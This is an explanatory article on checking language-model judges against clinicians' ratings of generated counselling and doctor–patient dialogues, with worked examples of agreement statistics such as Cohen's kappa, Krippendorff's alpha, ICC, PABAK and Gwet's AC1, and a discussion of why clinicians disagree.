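# Clinician and model ratings of generated clinical dialogue: when a model can stand in for an expert

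## What clinicians and models are asked to rate, and how agreement is measured

A generated dialogue is a conversation written wholly or partly by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In health research it is usually a counselling session or a consultation between a doctor and a patient. A real dialogue is a transcript of a conversation between people. Researchers use generated counselling sessions to train support chatbots, to let trainee counsellors practise on simulated patients, and to test counselling systems (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*).

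Researchers generate such conversations because real ones are hard to get. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe restrict who may see a therapy transcript, and historically clinics did not routinely make one, as Vu, Tan and colleagues note in *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025). Doctors now record more of their consultations, but researchers who want the recordings still have to handle patient consent and remove identifying details. Haider, Prabha and colleagues count these requirements among the main obstacles in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (2025). *CounselTraj* (2026), a method for planning long counselling dialogues before a model writes them, is motivated by the same shortage.

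Generating the dialogues takes little time by comparison. The four models Haider and colleagues tried took 23.6 seconds on average to write a plastic-surgery consultation. Vu and colleagues could not send their patient questionnaires to outside companies, so they ran seven open models on their own hardware. Each model wrote 2,090 therapy sessions, and a typical 15-turn session still took only about three minutes.

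Clinicians are the accepted judges of whether the dialogues are any good, but they are slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which physicians took around ten minutes to rate one summary of a patient's records, while a language model took 22 seconds. If a clinician needed as long to rate a therapy session, rating the output of one of the seven models would take about 350 hours.

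### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare dialogues. Most need no special training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that 132 set up the judge through its prompt. A typical prompt contains an instruction, a rubric (written criteria for each score or label), the dialogue, and a required answer format. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model act as an expert evaluator, reason step by step, and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a script extracts from the reply. Some researchers add a few dialogues that have already been rated, supply clinical guidelines, or average the scores of several models.

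A model's rating is itself generated text. The model produces whatever continuation its training makes likely after the prompt, which need not follow from the rubric. Li and colleagues conclude from the failures in their review that model judges imitate scoring behaviour and do not reliably apply a rubric as a decision rule. Their ratings therefore need to be checked against those of clinicians.

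An invented exchange illustrates what the judge can return. A client tells her counsellor that her manager corrected her in front of the whole team, that she has felt useless ever since, and that some nights she hopes she won't wake up. The counsellor says that being corrected in public sounds humiliating and that her low mood makes sense, then suggests writing down three things she did well each day. The client says she had never seen it that way, feels much better, and will start tonight.

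To give a **score**, the judge rates this one dialogue on a scale. Vu and colleagues worked with clinical professionals to design a rubric that runs from 0 to 2. For emotional validation, 0 means none, 1 means ineffective or badly timed, and 2 means appropriate and effective. The exchange would probably score 2, since the counsellor names the feeling at the right moment. The rubric also has an item for realistic conversation dynamics, where 0 means "too perfect", as when a client's despair lifts after one suggestion.

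Suppose another generator continues from the same opening, and its counsellor asks what the client means by not waking up. To give a preference, the judge reads both versions and answers A, B or draw. The order of presentation can sway a model, so Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave their judges every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

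To give **a label**, the judge sorts the dialogue into a category. *mR3* (2025), which trains models to rate text against arbitrary rubrics, defines the simplest case as a true-or-false verdict on whether a response is acceptable. The original exchange would fail if the criterion were that the counsellor follows up any sign of suicide risk.

The rating format affects how often a judge distinguishes between two replies. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies, both by scoring each reply separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties in 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison in 3.9%. The model used only about 20 distinct values on the 100-point scale, so it often gave the same score to replies it could tell apart. Researchers also use these two formats for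 whole conversations. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) has judges score one conversation from 0 to 10 or pick the more successful of two.

### Quality, realism and safety

Quality is how well the counsellor or doctor does the job, realism is whether people would talk that way, and safety is whether anything in the conversation could do harm, including by omission. An overall score would hide the differences in the invented exchange, which gets full marks for validation, none for realism, and fails on safety.

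Haider and colleagues had three clinically trained raters score each consultation from 1 to 5 on seven separate criteria, including medical accuracy, realism and empathy. According to Gong and colleagues, generated or partly generated counselling data can match or exceed real data on conventional measures such as the working alliance (the bond and shared goals between client and counsellor). Yet in the generated datasets they analysed, client and counsellor responded to each other less from turn to turn than people do. This is a good reason to rate realism separately, and a model's agreement with clinicians about quality does not show that it can judge realism.

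Safety criteria tend to be narrower. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) breaks the safety of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis into seven criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to help.

### Four uses of a rating

Researchers put ratings to at least four uses, and a model judge can be fit for one and unfit for another.

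Ratings can be used to rank generators. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts ranked counselling transcripts from competing generation methods by specificity, counsellor competence, conversational flow and other criteria. Other studies use ratings to estimate average quality. Haider and colleagues, for example, reported means generally above 4.5 out of 5. Ratings can also help researchers decide what to do with a single dialogue, such as whether to include it in a training set, and Vu and colleagues consider model judges useful for a first filter of this kind. Ratings can also identify harmful dialogues, as in the psychosis study.

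A judge that rates every dialogue one point too high still ranks generators correctly, but its averages are wrong. Three generators whose dialogues should average 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 would get 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6. A filter that keeps every dialogue with a score of 4 or more would then let through the ones that clinicians would give a 3. Random errors cancel out of the average over hundreds of dialogues, but each one can still put a single dialogue on the wrong side of the filter. An accurate average also doesn't show that a judge catches harm, because harmful dialogues may be so few that missing all of them would hardly change the average.

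Landesberg found that a judge whose scores correlate with reference scores overall can still be poor at picking the best reply to a prompt. GPT-5 scored four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a figure many teams would accept. But picking the reply it scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought over a random choice. This was because 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. Its scores and the reference scores tended to be higher for the same prompts, which raised the overall correlation but didn't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. A model that judges counselling sessions could fail in the same way. It could recognise that generated sessions about exam nerves go better than sessions about bereavement, but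 be poor at telling a good bereavement session from a bad one.

How a study uses the model's ratings also affects how much clinician work it can drop. Replacement means reporting the model's ratings alone, after checking them against clinicians' ratings. Supplementing means having clinicians rate a random subset and using their ratings to correct the model's ratings of the rest. Genovese and colleagues say model judges should be "supportive rather than substitutive", and Li and colleagues envision a co-pilot that passes uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. Sending experts only those cases is sensible triage, but it isn't supplementing as defined here, because experts learn little about the judge's errors on the other cases.

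### Measures of agreement

All of these checks compare the model judge's ratings with a clinician reference, which is the clinicians' combined rating of each dialogue. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of dialogues that two raters rate the same. In 13 healthcare studies that reported raw agreement between a model judge and experts, Li and colleagues found values from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

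Raw agreement flatters, because two raters who label at random will also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose clinicians and a model judge each label 100 dialogues as acceptable or unacceptable:

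| | Clinicians: acceptable | Clinicians: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: acceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model judge: unacceptable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 dialogues, so $P_o = 0.80$. Each uses "acceptable" half the time, so by chance both would choose it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases, and both would choose "unacceptable" in another 0.25. That makes $P_e = 0.50$ and kappa (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, the denominator is the agreement beyond chance that two raters would reach if they agreed on every dialogue, so this judge has achieved 60% of that. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

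Li and colleagues mention a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attribute the gap to one rating category being dominant. The table shows that a gap of this size can arise with two equally common labels. Class imbalance, where one label is far more common than the others, can make the gap much wider.

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The psychosis study uses it to describe its three judges' agreement with the human consensus, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 (substantial) and 0.56 (moderate). Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority for model judges. He proposes minimum values that rise with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work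 to 0.80 where deployment depends on the score, though the higher values are also his own proposals. The labels can also hide low agreement on particular criteria. In the psychosis study, agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for one judge to 1.00 for another.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, which makes sense for unordered labels but little sense for scores. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of how observers rate hospital staff's dealings with patients on a five-category scale, points out that under plain kappa, confusing two neighbouring positive categories would count as much as confusing a positive one with "restrictive". Weighted kappa uses the same formula but includes partial credit for near misses in both the observed and chance agreement terms. On a scale from 0 to 2, linear weights give a one-point miss half credit, and quadratic weights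 give it three quarters.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applies it to model judges, gives the formula

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if the ratings were shuffled among items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings: same or different for labels, the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with two or more raters and tolerates missing ratings, which suits studies where each clinician reads only part of the dialogues.

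The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the dialogues and not from the raters or noise. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on choosing subsets of items for checking model judges, writes one version as

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / k}$$

with $\sigma_\alpha^2$ the variance between dialogues, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the leftover variance and $k$ the number of raters whose scores are averaged. If the two variances are equal, a single rater has an ICC of 0.50 and the average of three raters has 0.75. A reported ICC therefore means little until one knows whether it describes one rater or an average. It also matters whether the version demands absolute agreement or only consistency, which ignores a constant difference between raters.

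Correlation ignores such a difference too. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order. Here is the lenient judge again, on five dialogues and a scale from 1 to 5:

| Dialogue | Clinician reference | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
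| 5 | 4 | 5 |

The judge never once gives the clinicians' score. The measures give very different accounts of this:

| Measure | Value on the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.65 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.68 |
| ICC for a single rater, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
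| ICC for a single rater, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |

All of these values are correct. The 1.00 is the relevant figure for ranking generators, but it doesn't help estimate average quality. A judge that was always too strict by the same amount would still have a high correlation, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two scores. Here that error is one point, which is easier to interpret than any coefficient in the table.

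A model can correlate well with human raters and still fail a test of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with human annotators who checked answers for accuracy. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of them also passed a test using kappa, which required a model to agree with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

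A judge can also have a poor kappa and still rank systems well. Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 pairs of replies from nine general-purpose chatbots, each pair with one human vote. Every judge agreed poorly with the human votes on individual pairs, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. The researchers then ranked the chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Two judges, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, reached a tau of 0.89, which means they put two of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. Most of their errors cancelled out because the study had about 120 comparisons for each pair of chatbots it matched up. Averaging was not enough for every judge, as the one with a kappa of 0.05 reached a tau of only 0.17,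 with fifteen pairs in the wrong order.

But the low kappas are partly an artefact of how ties were handled. Han and Kim excluded human votes for a tie, so any tie called by a judge counted as a disagreement, and ties made up 12% to 22% of the judges' verdicts. A single vote from an anonymous user is also an unreliable standard. Pooled ratings from several clinicians should be more reliable, provided the clinicians agree with one another.

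## Collecting clinicians' ratings and finding out how far they agree

Clinicians often agree less than researchers would like. Vu and colleagues had two therapists rate 35 of their generated sessions, five from each of seven models, on nine criteria for the therapist and four for the client. The ICC between the two therapists was 0.45. If that figure is for the average of their ratings, the ICC for a single therapist would be only about 0.29. The models' average scores for therapist skill ran from 11.3 to 15.3 out of 18, and the top three were within 0.1 of a point of each other. Those three can't be reliably ranked with only five sessions per model and so little agreement between raters.

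The figure is not unusual. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), blinded raters of simulated hearing consultations had the same median ICC of 0.45 on 14 scale items. On seven yes-or-no safety items the median was only 0.19, partly because raters nearly always answered yes to several of them. When a model judge is later checked against ratings that disagree this much, some of its apparent error comes from the clinicians' ratings.

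### Collecting the ratings

The first step is to choose raters trained in what they will rate. Laypeople are cheaper, but they miss things that trained raters notice. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how 94 members of the public and two raters from a university's professional counselling programme rated chatbot replies to people in distress. In 30 cases, both trained raters found that the reply endorsed or amplified the user's own view of events. A majority of the lay raters noticed this in only 18 of those cases.

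Researchers also have to decide how similar the clinicians should be. Raters from one school of therapy will probably agree more, but their ratings then reflect that school's idea of a good session. Vu and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote because, they say, their experts had different therapeutic orientations.

The next step is to write criteria that describe things a rater can point to in the transcript. Raters can agree more easily on "asks an open question about the client's feelings" than on "is empathic". In *TN-Eval*, Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that therapists judging therapy notes agreed far more when they used an itemised rubric than when they used plain 1-to-5 scales.

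Clearer instructions can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently sorted 100 political texts into two categories, then sorted them again using a codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new codebook themselves and were reading the texts for a second time, so familiarity may account for some of the gain. Most of the recent language models they tested also agreed more with the human coders under the new codebook, but two small ones agreed less, perhaps because the instructions had become too complex for them.

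The raters then practise together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session before they rated chatbot responses to mental health questions. The psychiatrists reviewed the scales, discussed what each score should mean, rated practice examples and talked through their differences.

A session like this can spoil the later comparison, because the clinicians may settle on conventions that the model isn't given. Nakamura and colleagues left out discussion for that reason. For clinicians, it seems better to hold the session and write every decision into the rubric before the real rating begins, so that the model gets the same conventions.

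Raters should not know where a dialogue came from. Jafari and colleagues hid which of four models had written each response. In one of their comparisons, Vu and colleagues hid whether the generator had received patient questionnaires. The trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* also did not see the model judges' ratings, which could have shifted their own ratings toward the models'.

Removing the label may not hide the source, because length or formatting can reveal it. Researchers can check by asking raters to guess the source. In *What Users Cannot See*, lay raters guessed whether the chatbot had been told to act as a friend, a therapist, or neither, and were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

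Measuring how far clinicians agree requires several of them to rate the same dialogues independently. It also helps to have each clinician rate a few dialogues twice. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how experts rate answers to clinical questions, uses repeated ratings to measure how often an expert gives the same rating again. If a clinician scores a dialogue 2 one week and 4 the next, differences in clinical views between raters can't explain the change.

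Finally, the model gets the same criteria, scale and transcript as the clinicians. *CQA-Eval* gave GPT-4o the experts' codebooks with minimal changes, and Vu and colleagues gave their panel of models the therapists' criteria and scale. Running the model several times is easy, but it mostly measures consistency, not whether the ratings are right. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), every model tested had a reliability of 0.92 or higher across five runs.

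### Combining the ratings

The clinicians' separate ratings then have to become one reference. Suppose three clinicians score how a counsellor handles a client's hint at suicide, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last of the three is the most senior:

| Dialogue | Ratings | Majority | Median | Mean | Senior rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
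| C | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2, 3, 5 | none | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |

Majority vote works well for labels, but on dialogue B it discards the rating of the one clinician who saw a serious failing, and on dialogue D it produces no result. The median produces a result for D, and a single extreme score can't move it far, but it also discards the dissent on B. The mean reflects the dissent but makes B look the same as C, which everyone found mediocre. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may match no clinician's actual judgement.

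Letting a senior clinician decide is quick, but the reference then reflects that person's habits. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested whether intensive care has a "super expert" whose ratings could serve as the reference. Eleven consultants had each rated the severity of the same 60 cases from A to E, with only fair agreement (Fleiss' kappa = 0.383; this statistic extends kappa to more than two raters). The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's ratings and tested all eleven classifiers on patients from another dataset, whose discharge or death was known. They concluded that there may not always be a super expert.

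Majority vote consistently led to suboptimal classifiers. In most cases, the best results came from combining only the consultants whose ratings a classifier could learn to reproduce. Researchers studying counselling dialogues can rarely run such a test, because a generated client has no later outcome against which to check the senior therapist's ratings.

The remaining option is to keep the whole spread of ratings and compare the model with that. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue for this where more than one rating is defensible. They point out that making raters choose a single option can create disagreement. Two clinicians may both think a piece of advice could reasonably be called premature or well timed. If one ticks "premature" and the other "well timed", they seem to disagree although they hold the same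 view. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters tick every option they find reasonable.

They tested the idea with five commercial models that rated texts for toxicity. Choosing a judge by the usual check, agreement with a single combined label, led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by their own method. However, estimating the spread of ratings takes more clinicians per dialogue. Somebody also still has to decide how many clinicians must object before a dialogue is dropped from a training set.

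### Which criteria experts agree on

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how far experts agreed on each criterion, then compared models against that agreement. They took 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Each dataset had its own questions, 21 in all. Three experts, three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a group of crowdworkers answered the questions.

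The experts were three of the paper's authors, all communication scholars rather than clinicians. One had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement. The conversations were much shorter than a counselling session, with median lengths from 72 to 385 words depending on the dataset. A human gave the support in all of them, so the results don't show how well a model rates generated counsellors.

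Between pairs of experts, quadratically weighted kappa ran from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Kumar and colleagues then took the median of the three experts' ratings as the reference and compared Gemini with it. Those kappas ran from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. For crowdworkers the median was 0.33. The table gives 13 of the 21 criteria, and its first column of figures is the median of the three expert pairs:

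| Criterion | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to themselves | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
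| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Shows empathy (one overall question) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

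The experts agreed most about things they could see directly in the transcript, such as whether the supporter asked a question, gave advice or told a story about themselves. They agreed less when they had to infer whether the supporter had understood, or how the words would come across.

The model tended to agree with experts more on the criteria where experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 criteria, agreement between experts correlated at 0.67 with agreement between experts and the model, while the corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was 0.17. A researcher can therefore use clinicians' agreement on a criterion to roughly predict whether a model judge will work for it.

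But the forecast can fail, as it did on dismissing emotions, where two experts typically agreed at 0.49 and the model reached only 0.17. In a separate comparison of all three models, each prompted in two ways, none got above 0.14. One reply that the experts marked as dismissive began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which turns a personal trouble into something everyone has. For counselling this may be the most worrying error in the table, because a dismissive reply can sound friendly. Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the paper, concedes in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that models might miss nuances an expert would recognise.

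Where the model seems to beat the experts, the use of a median rating as the reference is a simpler explanation than superior insight. On "communicates an understanding", experts 2 and 3 agreed with each other at 0.62, but expert 1 agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The pattern for validating emotions is similar. The median of three ratings mostly follows the two experts who agree, and expert 1's rating has little effect on it, so the model's 0.59 and 0.63 largely reflect agreement with those two.

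The model also had more guidance than the experts, who had only a brief overview and the questions. Its prompt contained several pages on good empathic communication, based on the authors' reading of the research, and three example conversations with expert scores. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that communication researchers normally train coders until they reach a minimum level of agreement, and that their experts' agreement figures are a lower bound. They cite work on a related coding scheme in which trained coders reached an alpha of 0.73.

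The 21 criteria overlap, so they don't amount to 21 separate tests. For 11 of them, the experts' ratings on the other criteria in the same dataset predicted more than 90% of the variation. "Validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" measured nearly the same thing.

Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, while no two experts differed in that way.

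The people who had shared their problems also rated the replies on six criteria, though, and their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' ratings (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the recipients and the crowdworkers were both just being generous. Even so, expert ratings measure skill as experts define it and may be a poor guide to how a reply felt to the person who got it.

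Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating the experts' median as the correct answer and reporting the model's accuracy. They tried this using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. They had to choose a cut-off to turn the seven-point scale into yes-or-no answers. When they compared crowdworkers with one expert on "accepted", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off. Reporting the model's kappa with the experts alongside the experts' kappa with each other avoids this problem.

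### Noise or a real difference of judgement

Sylolypavan and colleagues list four sources of disagreement: poor information or unclear guidelines, too little expertise, slips, and subjective judgement. A better rubric and better raters reduce the first two, and averaging ratings reduces the effect of slips. Subjective judgement is harder to deal with, because two competent clinicians can give different ratings, each for good reasons.

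Jafari and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that this happens. Their three psychiatrists rated 360 single responses on eight factors, and despite the 90 minutes of calibration, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The differences were systematic. Psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 4.19 out of 5, and psychiatrist C's averaged 3.64. On the factor for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

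In interviews afterwards, the raters explained why. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and marked down safe responses that were cold enough to drive people away. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that further calibration would only produce conformity.

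They make a convincing case that the psychiatrists were not careless, but a weaker one that better criteria couldn't help. The dispute over boundaries is about which rule to apply. A rubric could have separate items for whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and A and C would probably agree on both. They would still differ on how much each item should count, but the researchers can decide that openly as a matter of policy instead of leaving it to an average.

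Some disagreement would remain under any rubric. B pointed out that the same response can help one patient and harm another, and that two raters may picture different patients. Clinicians also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 in which kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation came from individual raters being inconsistent.

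Clinicians are unlikely to agree most where the stakes are highest. The psychiatrists differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, with average deviations of about 0.60 points, and least on ADHD, with an average deviation of 0.46.

The pattern of disagreement across texts is another clue to its cause. Nakamura and colleagues reran 14 text-classification tasks from political science with 13 models and themselves as coders. They set aside one human coder at a time and checked how often the models matched that person. In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, the models matched the set-aside coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed and 66% where they disagreed. Careless mistakes by coders would be spread more evenly across texts, so much of the disagreement probably comes from texts or rules that can be read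 in two ways.

The same distinction is useful for clinical dialogues. A model that contradicts a unanimous panel is probably wrong, so those cases are worth reading first. When the panel members disagree with each other, a mismatch with their combined rating is weak evidence against the model.

### What "as good as another clinician" can mean

Expecting a model to match clinicians perfectly makes little sense if the clinicians disagree, so many studies test whether the model agrees with clinicians as closely as they agree with one another. But the result depends on how the comparison is set up.

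*MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark of language models on medical tasks, compares a panel of models with the clinicians' average score. Its yardstick is the agreement between individual clinicians. This favours the models, because an average contains less random error than one clinician's score and is easier to agree with. If any two clinicians' scores correlate at $r$, and their errors are independent and equally large, a further clinician of the same quality would correlate with the average of three at

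$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1 + 2r)/3}}$$

With $r$ = 0.58 this comes to 0.68, so a model would have to reach about 0.68 to be as good as another clinician. A model that reached 0.60 would be slightly worse than the experts, even though 0.60 is higher than 0.58. Both 0.58 and 0.60 are median figures from Kumar and colleagues. They used kappa and a median of three, so the formula is only a guide, but it supports calling the model "close to the experts" and not "better than the experts".

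*What Users Cannot See* has a more extreme case. Its two trained raters had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other on whether replies endorsed the user's view, yet two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average. The paper says this doesn't mean the models outperformed the humans.

A fairer comparison treats the model like another clinician. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one coder at a time, as they compared the coders with each other. On the tasks where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64.

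Another fair design has a second group of clinicians rate the same cases, then compares both that group and the model with the first group. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this for diagnoses of hospital patients, and its panel of models was closer to the original experts on every score than the second group was. However, the second group rated only 30 cases, while the models rated 300, so the second group's figures are much less certain.

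Even a fair comparison can hide which clinicians the model agrees with. A model whose ratings closely followed psychiatrist A's would be as good as another clinician who shares A's views, but C would reject many of its scores. It therefore helps to report the model's agreement with each clinician separately.

The comparison also needs a minimum level of agreement among the clinicians. On boundaries and disclaimers, the psychiatrists' ICC was only 0.087. A model could match that figure and so appear interchangeable with a psychiatrist, but researchers would learn almost nothing from its scores about which responses were better.

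## Choosing an agreement statistic when most ratings are the same or tied

Most generated dialogues are fluent and harmless, so raters tend to give most of them the same rating. Agreement statistics can then differ so widely that a researcher could call the same model judge excellent or poor, depending on the statistic.

Suppose clinicians and a model judge each label 100 generated counselling sessions as safe or unsafe. Each flags five sessions as unsafe, but they have only two of those in common:

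| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: unsafe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Model judge: safe | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

### Six figures from one table

The clinicians and the judge agree on 94 sessions, so raw agreement is 94%. For Cohen's kappa, the chance that both say "unsafe" at random is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both say "safe" is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and

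$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.37$$

If both raters had called half of the sessions unsafe and still disagreed on six, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.88. Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and they have proposed several alternatives to kappa.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement for two labels at 0.50, no matter how often the raters use each one. With raw agreement of 0.94, PABAK is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88. The formula simplifies to twice the raw agreement minus one, so PABAK adds no information beyond raw agreement.

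Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the sessions, and on fewer of them when one label dominates. If $\pi$ is the average share of sessions that the two raters call unsafe, the estimated share of guesses is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, here 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. Two guesses coincide half the time, so chance agreement is 0.095. With observed agreement of 0.94, AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. When both raters call the same share of sessions unsafe, the chance terms of kappa and AC1 add up to 1, so kappa subtracts more for chance as the labels become more lopsided, while AC1 subtracts less.

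Sensitivity and specificity treat the clinicians' label as correct. The judge flagged two of the five sessions the clinicians flagged, so its sensitivity was 40%. It passed 92 of the 95 they passed, so its specificity was 96.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 68%, compared with 50% for labelling at random.

The table below adds two worse judges, one that never flags anything and one that flags five sessions the clinicians all passed. The last row shows the case with evenly split labels.

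| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 2 of 5 unsafe sessions | 94% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 40% | 0.68 |
| Never flags anything | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Flags 5 wrong sessions | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% | 0.47 |
| Finds 47 of 50 unsafe sessions | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.94 |

The judge that never flags anything scores higher on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 than the judge that finds two unsafe sessions. On AC1, it also scores higher than the judge that finds 47 of 50.

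### Whether the low kappa is an artefact

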